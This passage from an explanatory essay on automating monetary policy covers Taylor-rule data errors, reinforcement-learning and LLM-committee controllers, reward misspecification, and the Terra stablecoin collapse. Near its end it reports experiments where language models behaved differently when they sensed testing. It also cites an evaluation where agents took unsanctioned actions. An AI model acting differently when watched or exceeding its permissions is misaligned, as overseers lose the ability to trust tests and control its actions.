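where y is the *measured* gap. If the true gap is zero but the estimates keep showing −6, inflation settles at 8 percent. This is a different diagnosis from that of Clarida, Galí and Gertler, whose estimates suggested that the Fed before Volcker responded too weakly to inflation. On Orphanides's account, the Fed was responding to a slump that was much smaller than it looked, and a computer using the same official figures would have done much the same.

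### A neutral rate that nobody can observe

An error in the neutral rate changes the Taylor rule's prescribed interest rate twice as much as an equal error in the output gap, because the neutral rate has a weight of one in the formula and the output gap has a weight of one half. Taylor set the neutral rate at 2 percent, which was close to the economy's trend growth at the time, according to the Atlanta Fed's online calculator, the *Taylor Rule Utility*. By 2015, a prominent model's estimate of the neutral rate was just below zero. Using that estimate instead of Taylor's 2 percent would have lowered the prescribed interest rate by about two percentage points.

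Better models have reduced uncertainty about the neutral rate but not eliminated it. The Cleveland Fed (2025) estimated a neutral rate of 3.7 percent before subtracting inflation, when the Fed's actual rate was between 4.25 and 4.5 percent. Despite this gap, the model gave only a 77 percent probability that policy was restraining the economy. Estimates can also become unavailable in a crisis. The New York Fed suspended its widely used estimates in November 2020 because the pandemic had made output too volatile, and the Atlanta Fed's calculator carried the last value forward.

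AI now makes the neutral rate and the output gap harder to estimate. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) point out that AI is raising demand and supply together in *AI and the global economy*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements. US spending on data centres and related factories has reached 0.8 percent of output, and higher share prices encourage households to spend. AI may also raise what the economy can produce, but nobody knows by how much or how soon. Strong growth could therefore mean an overheating economy or a more productive one, and the two require different interest rates.

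Suppose AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, the median of the collected estimates, and the central bank misses this for four years. Potential output is then 2 percent higher than the bank believes. Its measured output gap is two points too high, so the Taylor rule sets the interest rate a point too high. If faster growth has also raised the neutral rate by half a point and the bank has missed that too, the two errors partly cancel and the interest rate is only half a point too high. If the bank instead counts on productivity gains that never arrive, it will set the rate too low, as the Fed did in the 1970s.

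The formula's coefficients may also become outdated. *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* (Lenzu, 2026) shows how AI could change the effect of a given output gap on inflation. Firms with better forecasting and scheduling may be able to expand without their costs rising much. But if expansion depends on scarce chips and specialists, costs may rise faster than before. Adopting AI may also reduce productivity at first, while firms reorganize. Lenzu therefore wants central banks to look more directly at firms' costs and pricing. Lenzu's summary for the New York Fed adds that they need to revisit both their benchmark estimates and the methods behind them.

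These uncertainties make "follow the rule" a vague instruction. The *Monetary Rules Report* (2026), a newsletter, compares several rules before Fed meetings. Two of the rules respond to nominal GDP, which is total spending in the economy, unadjusted for inflation.

| Prescribed rate, percent | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Taylor rule | 3.94 | 6.01 |
| Taylor rule with forecast inflation and gradual changes | 4.00 | 4.24 |
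| Nominal GDP growth rule | 5.83 | 4.25 |
| Nominal GDP level rule | 4.24 | 3.76 |
| Fed's actual range | 3.50–3.75 | 3.50–3.75 |

The original Taylor rule gave the lowest of the four rates in the January report and the highest in July. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) found that its set of rules prescribed rates only "a little above" the actual range for the first quarter, using core inflation, which excludes food and energy. In September, *Is the Fed Behind the Curve?* (Brooks, 2026) applied a Taylor rule to changes in the Fed's forecasts and got an increase of half a point over the following year. These calculations use different dates and inputs, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, a programmer told to install "the Taylor rule" in the summer of 2026 could have raised interest rates by well over two points or by hardly anything, depending on choices that the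 rule's name doesn't specify.

### When the interest rate reaches its floor

Even with perfect data, the rule may prescribe a rate that the central bank cannot set. Savers can hold cash, which pays no interest, so interest rates cannot fall far below zero. The European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan have set slightly negative rates, but the Fed never has.

The Fed's version of the Taylor rule uses unemployment in place of the output gap:

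i = r* + π + 0.5(π − 2) + (u* − u).

Here r* is the neutral rate, u is the unemployment rate, and u* is the unemployment rate the economy can sustain. In late 2009, unemployment was about 10 percent and inflation about 1.5 percent. With r* = 2 and u* = 5, the rule gives 2 + 1.5 − 0.25 − 5 = −1.75 percent. In the spring of 2020, unemployment averaged about 13 percent and inflation was about 1 percent. With r* = 0.5 and u* = 4, it gives −8 percent. Another common version, the balanced-approach rule, doubles the weight on unemployment and gives −6.75 percent for 2009 and −17 percent for 2020.

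In both crises the Fed cut its rate to between zero and 0.25 percent and bought huge amounts of bonds. It also lent to borrowers it does not normally deal with. From 2008 it supported the market for commercial paper (short-term company debt), lent to securities dealers, supplied dollars to foreign central banks and helped rescue the insurer AIG. In 2020 it brought back several of these programs and added others for corporate bonds, city and state governments, and medium-sized businesses.

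A formula that only sets an overnight interest rate could not have produced any of this. A programmer could add a menu of lending programs, with a trigger for each, and a menu written after 2008 would have been useful in 2020. But it would probably have lacked a way to finance banks' loans under the Paycheck Protection Program, which Congress created only after the pandemic began. Such lending also involves deciding which borrowers to help, which is hard to treat as a technical setting.

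Better programming can do more to offset the floor on interest rates. The Federal Reserve also tracks an adjusted Taylor rule, which keeps a running total of how far the floor has held the rate above what the standard rule prescribes. If the standard rule prescribes −2 percent for two quarters and the floor is about zero, the accumulated shortfall is about four points. When the standard rule later prescribes 1 or 2 percent, the adjusted rule subtracts the shortfall and still holds the rate at the floor. If people expect this longer period of low rates, that can support spending during the slump.

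Software might have an advantage here. Once the economy has recovered, a committee will be tempted to raise rates earlier than it promised, which is another case of time inconsistency. A program that officials cannot quickly change would make the promise more believable. But it would also keep rates low for the promised period if inflation returned sooner than expected, as it did in 2021, unless its designers had included an exception.

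### How the economy responds to the rule

The Lucas critique of 1976 applies to fixed rules too. A formula chosen because it performs well on past data may perform badly once people adjust to it.

Suppose decades of data suggest that people expect 90 percent of any excess inflation to last into the next year, and that each point by which the real interest rate exceeds neutral lowers next year's inflation by half a point:

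next year's excess = expected excess − 0.5 × (real rate above neutral).

Suppose inflation is two points above target, and past data show that the public expected 90 percent of any excess to last. A program estimated on these data calculates an expected excess of 1.8 points and sets the real rate 3.6 points above neutral to remove it. But the data came from people who had watched the central bank let inflation linger. If people trust the new program and expect only half of the excess to last, the expected excess is 1 point, and inflation ends up 0.8 points below target. The program has caused a needless slowdown because its model described how the public reacted to the central bank.

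The critique also weakens historical tests of rules, whatever their results. The Federal Reserve warns that its charts of past prescriptions do not account for how differently the economy would have evolved if officials had followed them. Orphanides accepts a similar limit. His work shows what the rule would have prescribed in the 1970s, but showing how much inflation would have followed would require a simulation, and the result would depend on the model used.

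The Lucas critique is a better argument against constantly re-optimized policy than against a fixed rule, because people can eventually learn a published formula that stays the same for decades, and their behaviour may then settle down. The main danger is during the transition, when designers have to choose the rule's coefficients before they have any data on how people behave under it.

### Reading the market's forecast

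Software that uses market prices to get around bad official data relies on circular reasoning, because a market forecast of inflation or spending already includes traders' guesses about what the central bank will do. Market prices do have advantages, since traders have money at stake and prices incorporate new information within seconds.

In their 1997 paper *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford found that if a central bank tries to hold private inflation forecasts exactly at its target, there is typically no equilibrium in which people's expectations are correct. They concluded that forecasts can be useful evidence but the central bank still needs its own model of the economy. In 2005, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin added that when a central bank steers expectations through its own statements, prices increasingly reflect those statements and reveal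 less of what traders know independently.

A small example shows the difficulty. Let s be the amount by which growth in total spending would miss its target if the controller did nothing. Traders know s, and they also know that the controller pushes against their forecast f with strength k. Their forecast must therefore satisfy

f = s − k·f, or f = s/(1 + k).

Suppose spending would miss its target by s points without intervention, and the controller offsets k points for every point by which the market forecast misses the target. If s is 2 and k is 1, the forecast misses by 1 point. If k is 9, it misses by only 0.2 points. The controller can still recover s from the smaller signal if k is known, by multiplying 0.2 by 10. But traders earn money from the difference between the target and the outcome, so they have no reason to trade if research and trading cost them the equivalent of 0.25 points.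 The price then stays on target, the controller does nothing, and spending misses by the full 2 points, which would have made trading profitable. Traders can profit from their information only if the controller leaves enough error to cover their costs.

In 2026, the Fed and the markets may have been looking to each other for guidance. Bill Dudley (2026), a former president of the New York Fed, argued in *Kevin Warsh's approach to Fed policy is deeply flawed* that this happens because markets price what they expect the Fed to do, not what it should do. He also criticized the chairman for refusing to explain the Fed's reaction function, the pattern by which it responds to events. The minutes of the Fed's July meeting (Federal Reserve, 2026) show that market prices fully reflected a rate increase by September, while the median respondent to the Fed's own survey expected no change that year or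 the next. A program designed to follow "market expectations" would have needed a way to choose between these two measures.

The Fed did raise its rate in September. Brooks saw nothing in the data to justify such a sharp change and thought Warsh had acted because markets had reacted badly to the earlier message. If so, the market partly caused the increase it had predicted. But inflation was above target, and Dudley had already seen a strong case for an increase, so the market may simply have been right.

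The market monetarists' proposal to steer policy by the price of nominal GDP futures has the same circularity. Holding that price exactly on target amounts to making k extremely large, which leaves hardly any profit for informed traders.

Scott Sumner, the economist most closely associated with the idea, wrote on Econlib in 2024 that he preferred a market to a central bank run by a single AI, because traders would use the best AI systems and the market would combine what they knew. A reader replied that if an AI reliably held spending at its target, betting against it would become pointless. The futures price would then reflect traders' confidence in the AI, and it would move only when they thought the situation was beyond the AI's control.

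Sumner answered that traders should in effect forecast the policy setting needed to hit the target, while the futures price stays fixed. Under the "guardrails" version, the central bank offers to buy contracts at, say, 3 percent growth in spending and to sell them at 5 percent. Heavy selling by traders at 3 percent is a warning that policy is too tight, and heavy buying at 5 percent is a warning that it is too loose. The useful signal is the quantity traders buy or sell, which can vary even though the price is fixed.

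This answers the simplest form of the objection well, but it removes much of the automation. Officials still have to steer policy between the limits, and traders have little reason to reveal what they know about misses too small to reach those limits. The market also needs enough well-informed participants to make its warnings reliable, and enough trading that one large investor cannot produce a false warning.

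### What better rules could fix

A well-designed rule can allow for bad data by responding to them less. Suppose true output gaps typically vary by 2 points, measurement errors also vary by 2 points, and the two are unrelated. The best estimate of the true gap is then half the measured one, because half of the variance in the measurements is error. In the earlier example, the controller would treat the reading of −2 as −1 and set 5 percent instead of 4.5, which is closer to the correct 6 percent but still too low. This correction works best when errors average out, so it would have helped much less in the 1970s, when the estimates were wrong in the same direction for a decade.

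Another solution is to leave the unobservable quantities out. The first-difference rule, which Hetzel credits with the good years of the 1990s, starts from last quarter's interest rate:

i(t) = i(t−1) + 0.5(π − 2) − (change in unemployment over the past year).

A first-difference rule needs no estimate of the neutral rate or the sustainable level of unemployment, so the worst estimation error of the 1970s could not have affected it. But it does not account for the delay before rate increases take full effect. If inflation stays at 3 percent and unemployment doesn't change, it raises the interest rate by half a point every quarter, or two points a year. Any controller that ignores the delayed effects of its earlier actions is prone to overshoot. In a 2025 version of the Cleveland Fed's *Simple Monetary Policy Rules*, the first-difference rule's rate climbed from 5.27 to 9.42 percent under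 one forecast, while the original Taylor rule's rate stayed close to 3 percent. The Federal Reserve says that research often finds more volatile inflation and employment under first-difference rules.

Orphanides leans towards a target for total spending, which requires no estimate of the output gap. Friedman's alternative of steady money growth also needs no such estimate, but the link between money and spending became unreliable in the 1980s. Defenders of rules also have some evidence that the choice of gap estimate matters less than the experience of the 1970s suggests. *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy* (2023) found that the association between rule-like policy and good US performance did not depend on any specific estimate of the gap.

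Better software could respond more cautiously to noisy data, track how long the interest rate has been at its floor, and account for earlier policy moves that have not yet taken effect. It could also process new statistics faster than a committee. But no controller, human or automated, can directly measure the true output gap or neutral rate, observe in advance how people will behave under an untried policy, or get an independent forecast from traders who are trying to predict the controller's decisions.

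Human officials have not done much better than the rule when working with bad data. In August 1970 the FOMC was evenly split over whether to ease policy further. One governor argued that without easing, output would be 5.5 to 6 percent below potential by the following spring, and the committee eased. The projection was accurate by the official figures, but it relied on a badly wrong estimate of potential output.

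Even so, the FOMC sometimes made better decisions than its data supported. In May 1975 the Fed's staff advised that the economy had enough slack for further easing to carry little risk of inflation, but the committee did not ease further. Throughout 1976 it kept its rate about two points above what the Taylor rule would have prescribed from the published figures. In January 1977 the government cut its estimate of potential output for 1976 by 4 percent, enough to justify those two points. Orphanides thinks policymakers may have anticipated part of the revision. This was one good year in a bad decade, but a program tied to the official series could not have adjusted until the revision was published.

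## Monetary policy learned by machines

A person chose the coefficients in every rule described so far. With reinforcement learning, a program tries out interest-rate decisions, receives a score for each, and gradually favours the ones that score well. The policy it learns can be much more complicated than a two-term formula. It might respond more strongly to inflation at 8 percent than at 3, or behave differently near the interest-rate floor, without anyone specifying those cases. But the program needs a lot of practice and can't practise on a real economy, so its designers have to build an artificial one.

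### Building the controller

A small, clear example comes from Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*. They began with quarterly US data from 1955 to 2025 and fitted a simple model of how one quarter leads to the next:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·i(t) + ε(t).

Here x stands for inflation, unemployment and the output gap, i is the interest rate, and ε is a random shock of a size typical of the historical data. The simulated economy consists of these shocks and the twelve coefficients in A and B.

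Each quarter the controller observes the state, which consists of the three numbers and the current interest rate. It then takes an action: cut the rate by half a point, leave it alone, or raise it by half a point. Its reward is minus the loss:

r = −[(π − 2)² + 0.5(u − 4.5)² + 0.1(Δi)²].

Here u is unemployment and Δi is the change in the interest rate. If inflation is 4 percent, unemployment is 5.5 percent, and the controller raises the rate by half a percentage point, the reward is −(4 + 0.5 + 0.025) = −4.525.

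The simplest learning method they tried is tabular Q-learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. Each entry, Q, estimates the total future reward from taking that action in that state and choosing well afterwards. Wang and colleagues divided each variable into six or seven ranges, which gives 1,512 states and 4,536 entries. After every simulated quarter, the program corrects one entry:

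new Q = old Q + 0.1 × (reward + 0.99 × best Q in the next state − old Q).

Suppose the entry for raising the rate is −600, the reward this quarter is −4.5, and the best entry in the next state is −580. The new estimate of the value of raising the rate is −4.5 + 0.99 × (−580) = −578.7. The program moves the entry a tenth of the way toward this estimate, to −597.9. It also picks a random action about one time in ten, so that it keeps trying alternatives. After training, it sets the interest rate by finding the row for the current state and taking the action with the highest entry. Deep Q-learning is similar but replaces the table with a neural network.

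The historical record covers only about 280 quarters, far too few to fill in 4,536 entries, but the simulator can generate as many quarters as computing time allows. One variant trained on 10,000 episodes of up to 20 years each, or up to 200,000 simulated years, and still did worse than the simpler version. The same twelve coefficients generated every episode, so the episodes added no new information about the American economy.

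### Results in simulated economies

The most encouraging result comes from *Optimal Monetary Policy Using Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which the economists Natascha Hinterlang and Alina Tänzer fitted equations to US data from 1987 to 2007 and used them to train controllers. The controllers did better than common Taylor-type rules and the Fed's actual policy, and the best reduced the central bank's loss by over 43 percent. Tests of the learned rules in eleven other economic models also gave broadly favourable results.

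The comparison with the Fed is biased in the controller's favour. Hinterlang and Tänzer fitted the equations to the whole period, so the controller was trained on an economy whose behaviour up to 2007 was already known, while officials in 1990 had to guess how the economy would behave. The period also leaves out the inflation of the 1970s, the financial crisis and the long spell of interest rates near zero. The comparison with Taylor rules is fairer, but a controller optimized for a particular set of equations should beat a formula that was not tuned to them. The results from the eleven other models are better evidence because the controller was not trained on those models.

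Wang and colleagues got a much smaller improvement. They describe nine learning methods, but their main results cover six, along with two Taylor rules and a policy of never changing the interest rate.

| Controller | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | −615 | 310 |
| Deep Q-network | −681 | 438 |
| Taylor rule | −683 | 502 |
| Actor-critic | −685 | 463 |
| Bayesian Q-learning (UCB) | −693 | 470 |
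| Taylor rule, stronger response to inflation | −696 | 517 |
| Never change the rate | −715 | 409 |
| Bayesian Q-learning (Thompson) | −715 | 404 |
| SARSA | −786 | 447 |

The return is the total reward over a simulated history of up to 20 years, with later quarters counting slightly less. Q-learning ranked first, but the evidence for this ranking is weak. The standard deviation of 310 shows how much the return varies between simulated histories, mostly because of random shocks. The average return is more certain because Wang and colleagues ran between 100 and 200 histories for each method. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the gap between Q-learning and the Taylor rule is about 59 with 100 histories and about 42 with 200. The gap is 67.5, or between 1.1 and 1.6 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two.

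Wang and colleagues call the difference between Q-learning and the deep Q-network negligible. If returns followed a bell curve and each method faced a randomly chosen history, Q-learning would earn the higher return only about 55 percent of the time. The winning policy also wasn't very good, since its average inflation loss of 8.63 corresponds to a typical miss of almost three percentage points from the inflation target.

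Another odd result is that never changing the interest rate did better than SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, and about as well as one of the Bayesian methods. This may be because the simulator gets the effects of interest rates wrong. The Fed tends to raise rates when it expects inflation to rise, so high rates and high inflation often appear together in the data. A simple regression can then understate how much a rate increase lowers inflation, or even get the direction wrong. *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2020) gives the example of airline tickets. Fares tend to be high when flights are full, but an airline that raised fares to fill its planes would lose passengers.

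*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) warns that small choices in setting up reinforcement learning can decide whether training succeeds, and that a program can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong. A ranking of methods may therefore partly reflect how well the researchers tuned each one.

### From the simulator to the economy

Reinforcement learning has worked very well in games such as chess and Go, which AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero could generate its own data because its simulator used the exact rules of each game. A simulated economy is only an estimate of the real one, and a controller can learn to exploit the simulation's errors.

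Suppose ten candidate policies would all produce a loss of 10 in the real economy, but the simulator misjudges each by about 1 in either direction, independently of the others. The policy that looks best will have a simulated loss of about 8.5 on average, so its designers will report a 15 percent improvement that doesn't exist. Searching through more policies makes this worse, and a learning program in effect searches through a huge number. Testing the winner in other models helps, as long as those models have different errors.

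Even a perfect estimate of today's economy would not be enough, because people would change their behaviour under the new controller, as Lucas argued. The simulated households in Wang and colleagues' study cannot change theirs, because their coefficients stay the same whatever the controller does. The controller is also trained and tested on the same equations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results mainly measure how well each method optimizes under known conditions.

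Hinterlang and Tänzer's main result has the same weakness, because it assumes that the fitted equations stay the same under the new policy. Their cross-checks partly address this. In standard models of this kind, people look ahead and adjust to the central bank's rule, but the models usually also assume that people know the rule. That is reasonable for a published formula and much less so for a neural network. If the public has to infer the policy from a few decisions a year, nobody can predict how long this will take or what people will do in the meantime.

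Retraining the controller on new data might not solve the problem, because people may change their behaviour after every revision, as firms did in Kydland and Prescott's tax-credit model. Companies deal with this by experimenting. Amazon can show different pages to different customers and compare what they buy, but a central bank has only one economy and, as Fernández-Villaverde points out, cannot change its interest rate just to see what happens.

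### Committees of language models

Large language models don't need to be trained in a simulated economy, because their training data already includes a great deal of text about the real one. Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair used them to simulate the FOMC's members and ran a simulated meeting before the real one took place, a project Sinclair discussed on the podcast Macro Musings in October 2025. Running the simulation in advance is a good safeguard, since the training data cannot include a decision that nobody has made yet, but one meeting provides very little evidence about accuracy.

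*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar system on more meetings. One agent extracts the market's odds of a rate change from futures prices, and another drafts three policy options. Three agents representing different types of committee member then study the economic data and the Fed's reports on regional conditions, debate the options and vote. The best version predicted 93.75 percent of the decisions in 2023 and 2024.

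The system got 15 of the 16 meetings right and the basic version got 14, so the improvement that Hou and colleagues attribute to a better prompting method amounts to a single meeting. With so few trials, a 95 percent confidence interval for the system's true accuracy runs from about 70 to almost 100 percent. Predicting "no change" every time would have been right in 9 of the 16 meetings.

The system's inputs also included the market's odds two days before each meeting, by which time traders have usually worked out what the Fed will do. Hou and colleagues compare their system with a linear regression, a random forest and an earlier simulated committee. A more demanding benchmark would have been to pick the outcome traders considered most likely.

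Some of the answers may also have been in the training data. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose stated knowledge cutoff is October 2023. Six of the 16 meetings took place before then, including all four at which the Fed raised its rate. Of the ten later meetings, seven ended with no change and three with a cut. The system must have got at least nine of these right, while always predicting no change would have got seven. That is a respectable result, but much less impressive than the overall score of 93.75 percent suggests. The system's perfect score on the 2018 meetings is even weaker evidence of its forecasting ability, since all took place years before the cutoff.

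Hou and colleagues reply that their agents reason from the data supplied for each meeting, and that such agents do better than models relying on what they learned in training. Their reply doesn't rule out recall, because detailed figures for a particular month could also help a model recognize the meeting.

Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025), in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, set a harder test in one respect. They sampled 60 meetings since 2000, half of them with no change in the rate, and left out stretches in which the Fed kept repeating the same decision. Seven agents, ranging from strongly hawkish (most worried about inflation) to strongly dovish (most worried about jobs), saw one another's votes and could change their own. Debate produced more accurate predictions than ordinary prompting. But because the meetings went back to 2000, most of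 the outcomes could have been in the models' training data.

Predicting the FOMC's decisions perfectly would not show that a machine can make good policy. A machine that matched the committee in August 1970 would have eased policy based on the same badly wrong estimate of potential output, and it would have been scored as correct. Judging policy requires comparing inflation and employment over the following years with what another decision would have produced.

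A simulated committee would also lose some of its best inputs if it replaced the real one. Market odds and the members' published rate forecasts are informative because they concern what a human committee will do. If software made the decision, the market odds would only be guesses about the software. Simulated committees look more useful for rehearsal, since officials could use them to find out which arguments a proposal is likely to face.

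### Objectives that go wrong

Reinforcement learning makes a controller good at whatever its reward measures, which may differ from what its designers want. Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law, usually summarized as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart formulated the law in 1975 after studying British monetary policy.

The British retail price index included mortgage interest payments, so raising the interest rate pushed measured inflation up in the short run. The government's 1992 inflation target therefore used a version of the index that excluded them. A program rewarded for keeping the original index low would have learned that cutting the interest rate lowers measured inflation almost immediately. It could have kept collecting this reward while cheaper borrowing pushed up other prices, at least until those increases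 outweighed the fall in mortgage interest payments.

A less obvious flaw in the reward Wang and colleagues used is that it treats 4.5 percent as the ideal unemployment rate throughout a simulation fitted to seventy years of data. Later estimates put the sustainable rate in the 1970s at about 6 percent or higher. Suppose it is 6. With inflation on target and unemployment at 6 percent, the controller receives a penalty of 0.5 × 1.5² = 1.125. If it overheats the economy until unemployment is 4.5 percent and inflation is 3 percent, the penalty is only 1. The designers have accidentally rewarded the controller for pushing employment above its sustainable level, which is the motive behind the inflation bias in Kydland and Prescott's argument. A well-meaning official could make the same mistake but might notice that 4.5 percent no longer made sense, whereas nothing would lead the program to revise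 its reward.

The reward also leaves out bank failures, the exchange rate and everything else a central bank sometimes worries about. The controller will choose a policy that improves inflation or unemployment even slightly, however much damage it does to these. Designers can add terms for the problems they anticipate, but each term needs a measurement and a weight.

A controller can also go wrong when the reward is right. During training, a program may learn to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward. Brunnermeier illustrates this with a hypothetical trading program rewarded for good returns at low risk. Long-term bonds gain value when interest rates fall, so in training data from decades of falling rates, holding them is nearly always a good idea. The program may effectively adopt holding them as its goal. When rates start to rise, it continues to pursue that goal skilfully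 and loses money. Duration measures how sensitive a portfolio's value is to interest rates, and a portfolio with a duration of 15 years loses roughly 15 percent for each percentage point that rates rise.

Computer scientists call this inner misalignment, and they call a reward that fails to capture the designer's intent outer misalignment. The two need different remedies. A better reward fixes the British price index problem, but the bond trader's reward was already fine. Its designers needed training data in which holding long bonds did not earn good returns, and there may have been hardly any such data from a period of falling rates.

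A central-bank controller could make a similar mistake. In the United States between 1987 and 2007, inflation seldom stayed high for long. A program trained on those years might learn to wait for any burst of inflation to pass, and this would look sensible in every test on data from that period. Human officials at the Fed also waited in 2021, expecting inflation to be temporary. But they could read about the 1970s and change their minds within a year, whereas a controller trained only on the calm years would have little evidence about persistent inflation to draw on.

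LLM agents do have the 1970s in their training data, but it is harder to know whether a test predicts their later behaviour. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which language models changed their behaviour when there were signs of monitoring or testing. The researchers set up these situations deliberately, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Still, they make a trial run less reassuring for a central bank. Brunnermeier also cites an August 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with the AI companies' cyber safeguards switched off.

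### Fernández-Villaverde's objections

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania who uses machine learning in his research, wants it to give the FOMC better information but denies that it could ever replace the committee. He has two objections besides the Lucas critique.

One problem is a shortage of data. Reliable quarterly figures for US output begin in 1947, which gives 292 observations by the end of 2019. Fernández-Villaverde estimates that training a complex neural network usually requires about ten million observations, or perhaps 100,000 with a careful design. Collecting even 100,000 quarterly observations would take 25,000 years. Old observations also become less useful as the economy changes, and economists studying monetary policy often discard everything before the early 1980s. Data on individual households are more plentiful, but they don't show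 how the whole economy will respond to a different interest rate.

The shortage of data is a weaker objection to training a controller than it was in 2020. A language model starts with knowledge drawn from economic history and from many countries, and a simple controller such as a Taylor rule needs very few observations. But the shortage also makes controllers hard to test, and better models don't help with that. Given the variation from one history to the next, confirming a gap as large as the one Wang and colleagues found between Q-learning and the Taylor rule at two standard errors would take about 300 independent 20-year histories for each controller, or about 6,000 years apiece. A central bank could learn from experience fairly soon that a controller was terrible, but not that it was 10 percent better than the alternative.

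The other objection, which Fernández-Villaverde considers the most serious, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. The knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, who often have no reason to reveal it. Fernández-Villaverde's example is the teaching timetable in his own department. Assigning about 32 professors to courses optimally takes a couple of hours with a spreadsheet, but the professors have an incentive to ask for small classes on familiar subjects, even if they wouldn't much mind teaching a large new course that students would prefer. If the department let them name a price for each course, they would exaggerate how much they disliked the unpopular ones. More computing power wouldn't solve this problem, because the calculation would still rely on what the professors chose to report.

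The argument that knowledge is scattered among many people is a strong one against having an algorithm plan an economy or set the terms of every loan. It seems much weaker against an algorithm that sets a single overnight interest rate, because the FOMC already sets that rate centrally without having that knowledge. If scattered knowledge makes it impossible to set the rate well, the problem is central banking itself, and replacing the committee with software makes little difference. The objection does count against controllers that rely on surveys or market prices, because people who know that their answers or trades affect the interest rate have a reason to distort them.

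### The proposal for "Milton"

There are still calls for an algorithmic Fed. Sebastian Mallaby's essay in the New York Times was headlined "Price Stability. Max Employment. Leave It to the Bots." Fitzgerald quotes Mallaby's claim that thanks to advances in AI "the time for an algorithmic Fed has come".

The name Milton fits the headline rather badly, since Friedman's computer would have ignored employment. A machine that pursued both stable prices and maximum employment would need an estimate of how much employment the economy can sustain and a weight for each goal. Friedman wanted to spare the central bank these judgments. A modern Milton could be a published formula, a trained network or a committee of language models. The formula depends on bad estimates but is easy to check. The network may have learned to exploit a faulty simulator, and the language models may mostly have learned what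 the FOMC usually does.

Fitzgerald, a technology blogger, has adopted the name for his own "Federal Agentic Market Committee", which issued a statement in October 2026 and is due to meet again in December. Running a machine alongside the real committee is cheap and harmless, and it could expose gross errors before anyone gave the machine authority. But it cannot show that the machine's policy is better, because when the two disagree, the economy responds only to the rate the Fed sets.

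Enthusiasm for AI in economics had been growing before the essay appeared. In October, Irwin and Brown (2026), in *Robot economists' rise*, called AI tools "shockingly good" at much of the profession's work, but thought these abilities had far outpaced anyone's understanding of how to oversee them. Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist, told them that his conversations with colleagues were a mixture of "excitement, angst and confusion". Other veterans of economic policy responded to Furman's claims about AI's usefulness for policy, and Irwin (2026), in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*, reported their worries about depending on it too heavily. That discussion was mostly about research and advice, and letting software set the interest rate would go much further.

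Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, is among the enthusiasts, and Cockburn's *Is a robot running the Fed?* (2026) describes his faith in AI as "messianic". But Warsh's promises are more modest than that headline suggests. He expects AI to transform monetary policy by improving forecasts, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Chair Warsh says AI will fundamentally change how monetary policy is made* (2026). He complained that the Fed has to "torture data with old-fashioned models" to find the underlying trend in inflation, and said this would soon end.

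Better forecasts would improve the measurements used to stabilize the economy and leave people in charge of the decision. They could make a real difference, given how much damage bad data did in the 1970s. Warsh has shown no sign of wanting to go further, and he is unlikely to support a binding algorithm because he dislikes committing the Fed even to a hint about future rates. He has set up five task forces, including one on inflation, to review how the Fed works, and they are due to report at the end of 2026. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, reacted somewhat sceptically to the task forces, and Adam Posen sympathized with that reaction on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast.

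## Algorithmic stablecoins and why they collapsed

No central bank lets software set its interest rate, so the closest thing to a real trial of monetary policy by code comes from stablecoins, private tokens usually pegged to one US dollar. They are recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. Most issuers hold dollars or short-term government debt worth as much as the tokens they have sold. An algorithmic stablecoin lacks full outside reserves and relies on programmed changes in supply or incentives to hold its peg. Its target is a price of one dollar, its measurement is a feed of market prices, its controller is usually a fixed formula, and its instrument is the quantity of tokens.

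The largest of these coins, TerraUSD (UST), had a supply of about 18.5 billion in early May 2022. A week later each one was worth less than 20 cents. In *Crypto-Enabled Fraudster Sentenced For Orchestrating $40 Billion Fraud* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, put investors' losses on UST and its sister token LUNA at over $40 billion. The coin's backing would have been inadequate under any management, and people made several of the decisions that mattered most, so the collapse is weaker evidence against leaving a currency to software than it looks.

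### Terra's mechanism

Do Kwon and Daniel Shin founded Terraform Labs, the company behind Terra, in 2018. Its program let anyone exchange one UST for a dollar's worth of newly created LUNA, or a dollar's worth of LUNA for one new UST. Suppose UST trades at 98 cents. As the Richmond Fed's *Why Stablecoins Fail* explains, a trader can buy one, exchange it for a dollar's worth of LUNA, sell the LUNA and keep two cents. The program destroys the UST it takes in, so the supply shrinks until the price is back at a dollar. If UST trades above a dollar, traders profit by doing the reverse.

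Such a controller avoids most of the Taylor rule's measurement problems because it needs no forecast and no estimate of the output gap or neutral rate. The program's one essential input was the price of LUNA, which exchanges reported continuously and the program updated every 30 seconds.

The weakness was that the program paid UST holders in LUNA. *Anatomy of a Run*, by Liu, Makarov and Schoar, compares UST to debt that never falls due and that its holders can convert into LUNA. Terra was roughly like a company that promised to pay its debts in its own shares, which works only as long as somebody wants the shares. Economists call such backing endogenous collateral, because its value depends on confidence in the thing it backs. Unlike a Treasury bill, which keeps its value if the stablecoin it backs fails, LUNA was bound to lose most of its value if UST failed.

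### How redemption dilutes the backing

Suppose there are 100 LUNA worth V dollars in all, and people redeem 100 UST at once. The program has to create n new LUNA so that the redeemers' share of all LUNA is worth $100:

V × n/(100 + n) = 100, or n = 10,000/(V − 100).

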